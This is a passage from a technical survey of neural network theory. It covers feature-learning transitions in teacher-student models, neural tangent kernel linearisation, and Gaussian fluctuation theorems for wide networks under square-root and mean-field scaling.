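The alignment happens suddenly, at a critical value of n/d². The error depends on whether the teacher's hidden weights are Gaussian or ±1 only when n/d² is above this value. The change is most visible for odd activation functions, which have no quadratic term. With erf(z/√2) neurons, the error stays at 4.5% of the output's variance until the transition and then drops.

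If all output weights are equal, almost all neurons align at the same transition. Otherwise, the student first learns the teacher's neurons with the largest output weights. Output weights of ±3/√5 and ±1/√5 gave two separate transitions, and a continuous distribution gives an infinite sequence of them. With the activation function z² and Gaussian hidden weights, however, the student can learn the quadratic matrix but never the individual neurons, because many rotated versions of the teacher's weights produce the same labels.

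Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, locate the transition by comparing two solutions of the equations, one with aligned neurons and one without. For each solution they compute the average log-normalisation of the posterior, which plays the role of ln V. The solution with the larger value describes the typical student.

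### Tests of the joint-Gaussian theory

The main simulations used d = 150 and p = 75 and sampled weights from the posterior with Monte Carlo methods. When sampling started at the teacher's weights, the errors for several activation functions closely matched the predictions, as did the overlaps between student and teacher neurons. These runs show that the aligned solution exists and has the predicted error, but not that an algorithm can find it without that starting point.

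The tested algorithms could not always find the aligned solution. With ReLU neurons and equal output weights, sampling from a random start stayed on the unaligned solution, and the optimiser Adam reached an error close to that solution's. When algorithms did find the aligned solution for discrete output weights, the time they needed grew exponentially with d. The theory therefore describes what can be learned from the data, which can differ from what training achieves.

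*Statistical physics of deep learning* shows the benefit of learning the hidden weights. With the same d and p, an optimally trained network had a lower error than random features models with 33,750 features, about three times the network's parameter count. The paper also extends the theory to deeper networks, in which each layer has its own transition.

Barbier and colleagues do not expect their formulas to be exact. Besides the unproved Gaussian step, the calculation replaces the distribution of the quadratic matrices with a simpler one, so a small discrepancy with simulations could come from either approximation. For z² with Gaussian weights, where rigorous results exist, the formula's log-normalisation is within 1% of the true value. Applied naively, however, the formula predicts an alignment that does not occur, although numerical error could explain this.

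### Leaving out one neuron

*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) reaches similar conclusions without replicas. Its central limit argument is closer to the one for a plain sum of neurons. The paper assumes that n is much larger than d, that the activation function has no quadratic term (as is true of odd functions), and that the teacher's hidden weight vectors are orthonormal. With v_i = a_i/√p and the v_i² adding up to 1, v_i² is neuron i's share of the output's variance.

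The argument singles out one teacher neuron:

1. Split each label into the contribution of neuron i, the contribution of all other neurons, and label noise with variance Δ.
2. Subtract the student's best estimate of the other neurons' contribution. What remains of it is the student's uncertainty about p − 1 neurons.
3. This remainder is a sum of many weakly dependent terms, none of which dominates. Treat it as Gaussian noise, independent across examples. Its variance is approximately ε, the student's mean squared error.
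4. The student now has to find a single neuron from labels with noise of variance Δ + ε, a problem whose solution is known.

Step 3 still holds if one neuron has a very large output weight, because such a neuron is easy to learn and little uncertainty about it remains once the student has learned it. If only a few neurons remain unlearned, their sum is not Gaussian, but it is negligible next to the label noise.

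How well the student can learn neuron i depends on the signal-to-noise ratio

λ_i = (n/d) v_i² / (Δ + ε).

Since n is much larger than d, the student learns the linear part anyway, and the argument can leave it out. Let g(q) = Σ_{k≥3} c_k² q^k be the covariance that remains. The overlap q_i between the student's neuron and the teacher's is the value of q between 0 and 1 that maximises

λ_i g(q) + q + ln(1 − q).

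The error is then ε = Σ_i v_i² (g(1) − g(q_i)), and one solves the equations for all q_i and ε together. Each overlap q_i is zero until λ_i reaches a threshold, and then it jumps. For σ = H_3, where g(q) = q³, it jumps from 0 to about 0.65 at λ_i ≈ 1.46. If Δ + ε = 1, a neuron that contributes 1% of the output's variance becomes learnable at about 146d examples.

As n grows, the neurons cross the threshold one after another. Each learned neuron contributes an error of order d/n, and each unlearned one an error of order v_i². If v_i falls off like i^(−β) with β > 1/2, the number of learnable neurons grows like (n/d)^(1/(2β)). The error therefore falls like n^(1/(2β) − 1), or 1/√n for β = 1, until all neurons are learnable, and like 1/n afterwards.

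The unlearned neurons act as extra label noise, so a smaller teacher with noisier labels would be just as hard to learn. This fits an experiment in which Nguyen and Barbier trained students with Adam on a teacher of width 100. Students with about as many neurons as the teacher had learnable ones reached a lower test error than students of width 100, which overfitted the directions they could not learn.

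Nguyen and Barbier describe the derivation as non-rigorous. Besides the Gaussian noise in step 3, it assumes that each q_i settles at a fixed value and that a student neuron has only small overlaps with the other teacher neurons. They prove that these overlaps are small when all output weights are equal. For output weights of comparable size, their equations agree with the replica calculation, though both rely on a Gaussian assumption. Monte Carlo simulations with d = 200 and p = 100 matched the predicted errors and overlaps, but they started with the learnable neurons set to the teacher's weights, so they do not test the predicted number of learnable neurons.

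## What gradient training does to the Gaussian output

As in case (a), the input x is fixed and the initial weights are random, and the network's output is Gaussian before training. Gradient descent then updates every neuron using the same errors, so the neurons are no longer independent. What remains Gaussian depends on whether the network divides the sum of its neurons by √p or by p.

### How far each neuron has to move

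Suppose the inputs have length one, the hidden weights are standard Gaussian, and the output weights have mean zero and variance one. To fit labels of order one, training must change the output by an amount of order one.

Under square-root scaling, the derivative of f with respect to w_i is a_i σ′(w_i·x) x/√p, so gradient descent moves each hidden weight vector by about 1/√p. These small movements can change f by order one because they are coordinated. Before training, the p contributions a_i σ(w_i·x) have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum is only of order √p. Gradient descent moves every neuron in the direction that brings f closer to the label, so the p changes of size 1/√p add up to order √p as well, which is order one after dividing by √p.

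The network's curvature hardly matters at this scale. Each of the p second-order terms contains a squared movement of order 1/p. Even if all the terms have the same sign, their sum is of order one, and dividing by √p makes it negligible.

Under mean-field scaling, the same small movements would change the output by only 1/√p, so each neuron has to move by order one. Movements that large make the second-order terms as large as the first-order ones.

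| | Square-root scaling | Mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Random part of the output before training | 1 | 1/√p |
| Movement of each pre-activation | 1/√p | 1 |
| The same movement at p = 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Output at infinite width | Random | Deterministic |

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* measures these movements under square-root scaling in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the first and last layers' weights shrank like 1/√p.

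### Training a linearised network

If the weights barely move, a first-order expansion around their initial values can replace the network. This linearised network is linear in the changes to the weights, but still non-linear in x. Its training depends on the neural tangent kernel, which at infinite width is

Θ(x, x′) = K(x, x′) + x·x′ E[σ′(w·x) σ′(w·x′)].

The first term comes from training the output weights and the second from training the hidden weights. Suppose gradient descent takes very small steps on the squared loss for one training example, with input x_1 and label y. Let t be the learning rate times the number of steps.

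1. The output at x_1 changes at the rate −Θ(x_1, x_1)(f − y), so its distance from the label shrinks by the factor exp(−Θ(x_1, x_1) t).
2. At any other input x, the output changes Θ(x, x_1)/Θ(x_1, x_1) times as much.
3. The trained output is therefore f_t(x) = f_0(x) − [Θ(x, x_1)/Θ(x_1, x_1)] (1 − exp(−Θ(x_1, x_1) t)) (f_0(x_1) − y).

The output f_t(x) is a constant plus a weighted sum of the two initial outputs f_0(x) and f_0(x_1). These are jointly Gaussian in the infinite-width limit, so f_t(x) is Gaussian at every time t. With n examples, matrices replace the numbers and the argument is the same.

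For ReLU neurons and inputs 60 degrees apart, Θ(x_1, x_1) is 1 and Θ(x, x_1) is 0.47. At t = 1, the output at x_1 has mean 0.63y, and its standard deviation has fallen from 0.71 to 0.26. After long training, the output at x_1 equals y for every draw of the initial weights. The output at x then has mean 0.47y and a standard deviation of 0.57, so most of its randomness remains.

Bayesian prediction with the same prior would give a mean of 0.61y. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* shows that gradient training agrees with Bayesian prediction if only the output weights are trained. When all the weights are trained, the output is still Gaussian, but its distribution is generally not the posterior of any probabilistic model.

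The squared loss is essential here. Under the logistic loss, with a label of +1 and Θ(x_1, x_1) t = 5, training changes initial outputs of −1, 0 and 1 to 1.16, 1.50 and 1.92. The outputs are no longer evenly spaced, so a Gaussian initial output does not stay Gaussian.

At finite width, the kernel is random. For the ReLU example, Θ(x_1, x_1) has a standard deviation of √(3/p) across draws of the initial weights, which is 17% of its mean at a width of 100 and 1.7% at 10,000. Training speed therefore varies between networks, which makes the output slightly non-Gaussian.

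In Hu and Lu's experiment, the outputs on training examples were not Gaussian. This doesn't conflict with the results above, because they looked at one network's outputs across many examples, whereas here the example is fixed and the initial weights vary.

### A bound at any training time

Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, bound the error for a network that trains all its weights on the squared loss. They compare its output at a new input with the Gaussian from linearised training. At time t, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two is at most

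r [ A₁ log p / (λ³ p d) + A₂ d (1 + t⁸) / (λ^r p^(r/4)) ].

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of Θ values at the training inputs, and r is a fixed number of at least 5. The constants A₁ and A₂ do not depend on the width, the input dimension or the time, but Mosig García and colleagues give no values for them. The theorem assumes that:

1. all initial weights are independent standard Gaussians, with the factor 1/√d inside σ;
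2. σ and its slope are bounded and Lipschitz, which allows tanh but excludes ReLU;
3. λ is positive;
4. the width is large enough relative to λ, the training inputs and the labels.

At a fixed time, the distance is of order √(log p/p), compared with 1/p for untrained networks. Mosig García and colleagues suspect that a better estimate is possible. As the input dimension d grows, the first term of the bound falls and the second rises.

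If r = 5 and the other factors are ignored, the second term is small only while t is much smaller than p^(5/32), which is about 4 at a width of 10,000. A larger r allows t to grow like any chosen power of p, but it also raises the power of 1/λ. The factor t⁸ comes from rare draws of the initial weights, for which the proof has only crude estimates, and it is unclear whether this factor is sharp.

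The theorem as stated also omits a term that appears in its proof. The proof compares the network with its linearisation, then the linearisation with the Gaussian. For a new input, the second comparison gives a term of order (1 + t²)/p. If that term belongs in the bound, the guarantee covers only times much shorter than √p, which is 100 at a width of 10,000.

For logistic neurons, inputs of length √d, labels of ±1 and r = 5, the fourth assumption requires a width of about 1,700 with one training example and at least 350,000 with ten.

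Simulations suggest that much narrower networks are also close to Gaussian. Mosig García and colleagues trained 10,000 networks at each of several widths from 2 to 256 on a single example, and the measured distance from the Gaussian fell roughly as a power of the width. They also trained 100 networks of width 700 and 100 of width 1,000 on two examples, and the Gaussian's mean and 95% band described the trained functions well. These tests used one-dimensional inputs, so they provide little evidence about harder problems.

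### A deterministic limit under mean-field scaling

When neurons move by order one, linearisation is no longer accurate. Theorists instead follow the distribution of the neurons, which puts a weight of 1/p on each pair (a_i, w_i). The output is the average of aσ(w·x) over this distribution.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos study stochastic gradient descent that uses a new random example at each step. One step moves a neuron by only about 1/p, so they let the number of steps grow in proportion to the width and measure time as t = steps/p. In the limit, every neuron follows the same equations:

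da/dt = α E[(y − f_t(x)) σ(w·x)],

dw/dt = α E[(y − f_t(x)) a σ′(w·x) x],

where α is the learning rate and the averages are over examples. The other neurons enter only through the output f_t. As before training, this output becomes deterministic as p grows. Neurons that start out independent then stay independent in the limit, although each may end up far from where it started.

At finite width, f_t deviates from its limit by about 1/√p, and this deviation affects all the neurons at once. The deviation is approximately Gaussian, and its effect on the neurons is linear to leading order. The scaled sum therefore stays Gaussian, but its variance changes, as in the earlier example of a shared shift 3r/√p with Gaussian r.

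### What is Gaussian around that limit

The fluctuation theorem concerns the difference between the actual distribution of neurons and its deterministic limit, multiplied by √p. This difference converges to a Gaussian process, in the sense that the averages of any finite set of smooth functions over the neurons have jointly Gaussian deviations. Applied to the function aσ(w·x), the theorem gives

f_t(x) ≈ f̄_t(x) + G_t(x)/√p,

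where f̄_t is the deterministic limit and G_t(x) is a Gaussian variable with mean zero.

Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty In Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks*, derive an explicit formula for the variance of G_t(x), which has two parts. The first comes from the random initial weights. It equals the variance of a single neuron's eventual influence on the output, including its effect on the other neurons, when that neuron's starting point is random. The second comes from the random choice of training examples and accumulates over time. Averaging each gradient over a batch of B examples divides this second part by B.

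Neither the distribution of the neurons nor that of the output over random inputs becomes Gaussian. In one regression problem, Descours and colleagues use the target x³, with x uniform between −1 and 1. The output of a network that has learned this target has an excess kurtosis of 0.77 over random inputs, at any width. At a fixed input, the output's deviation from the limit is still approximately Gaussian over repeated training runs.

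*Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training* (Descours and Lacour, 2026) extends the theorem to smooth non-linear quantities such as the loss. The Gaussian term comes from the quantity's first derivative, so it vanishes when that derivative is zero. For example, if f̄_t(x) equals the label, the squared error at x is about G_t(x)²/p, which is of order 1/p and has a chi-squared shape.

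The proof of the fluctuation theorem needed several repairs. In *Law of large numbers and central limit theorem*, Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2022) proved it again for batches of examples and for training with added noise. In the published version, Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2024) call several key proofs by Sirignano and Spiliopoulos not fully satisfactory. The 2026 paper fills a gap in their own argument by proving that the noise from the training examples is independent of the initial fluctuations. All versions assume a smooth activation function with bounded derivatives.

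The theorem also requires the noise added to the weights to be small. If each step adds Gaussian noise of size p^(−β) to every weight, the mean squared weight rises by p^(−2β) per step, and by t p^(1−2β) over tp steps. This increase is negligible compared with fluctuations of order 1/√p only if β > 3/4. Descours and colleagues prove the theorem for that range and find that at β = 3/4 an extra term appears, which grows linearly in time. Simulations with 20,000 neurons showed the same change in behaviour.

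### Fluctuations after long training

Fluctuations could grow during training, since each deviation changes the later gradients. *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks* (Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues, 2020) studies gradient descent on a fixed training set. It proves, under any of several sets of conditions, that the long-run mean squared fluctuation on the training inputs is no larger than it would be for p neurons drawn independently from the final distribution.

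If the limiting network fits the training data exactly and its loss falls faster than t^(−4), the fluctuations on the training inputs vanish at the scale 1/√p. The reason is similar to that in the linearised example, where the trained output at x_1 equals the label whatever the initial weights were. The result does not rule out fluctuations of order 1/√p at new inputs.

Chen and colleagues let the width go to infinity first and the training time second, so their result does not establish how long a network of a given width follows the limit. Descours and colleagues describe whether the limiting distribution of neurons converges as training continues as a difficult open problem in general.

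### Does a Gaussian output rule out feature learning?

Under square-root scaling, the output stays Gaussian because the hidden neurons hardly change. According to *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues called this "lazy training" and argued that infinitely wide networks of this kind may be too simple to describe realistic ones. Mosig García and colleagues cite a result by Greg Yang and Edward Hu that such networks cannot learn features in the infinite-width limit. On this view, the Gaussian output is a sign that the theory omits the main advantage of training the hidden weights.

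One empirical reply comes from *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, which reports excellent agreement between finite networks and their linearisations, including for a wide residual network, an architecture used in practice for images. The Gaussian theory also accurately described how predictions varied between networks with different initial weights. These results support the approximation for the networks tested, but they do not show that networks which learn features behave the same way.

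The mean-field theorems are stronger because they prove that the fluctuations stay Gaussian when the hidden weights move by order one. Under square-root scaling, the Gaussian gives the full distribution of the trained output, with a mean and variance that follow from two kernels. But under mean-field scaling it describes only the deviation from f̄_t, which is about 1% at a width of 10,000 or 10% at a width of 100. One has to solve the non-linear equations for the neurons to find f̄_t, which contains what the network has learned.

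The variance of that deviation can still be useful, since it measures how much predictions depend on the random initial weights and the order of the examples. Researchers usually estimate it by training many networks. Descours and colleagues trained 20,000 networks with 2,000 tanh neurons each on the x³ problem and compared the variance of their outputs with the formula. The two agreed well across the range of inputs, although the formula was evaluated using a network of width 10,000 in place of the exact limit. The comparison tested only the variance, not the Gaussian shape, and each neuron had two trainable weights. They leave higher-dimensional problems to future work.
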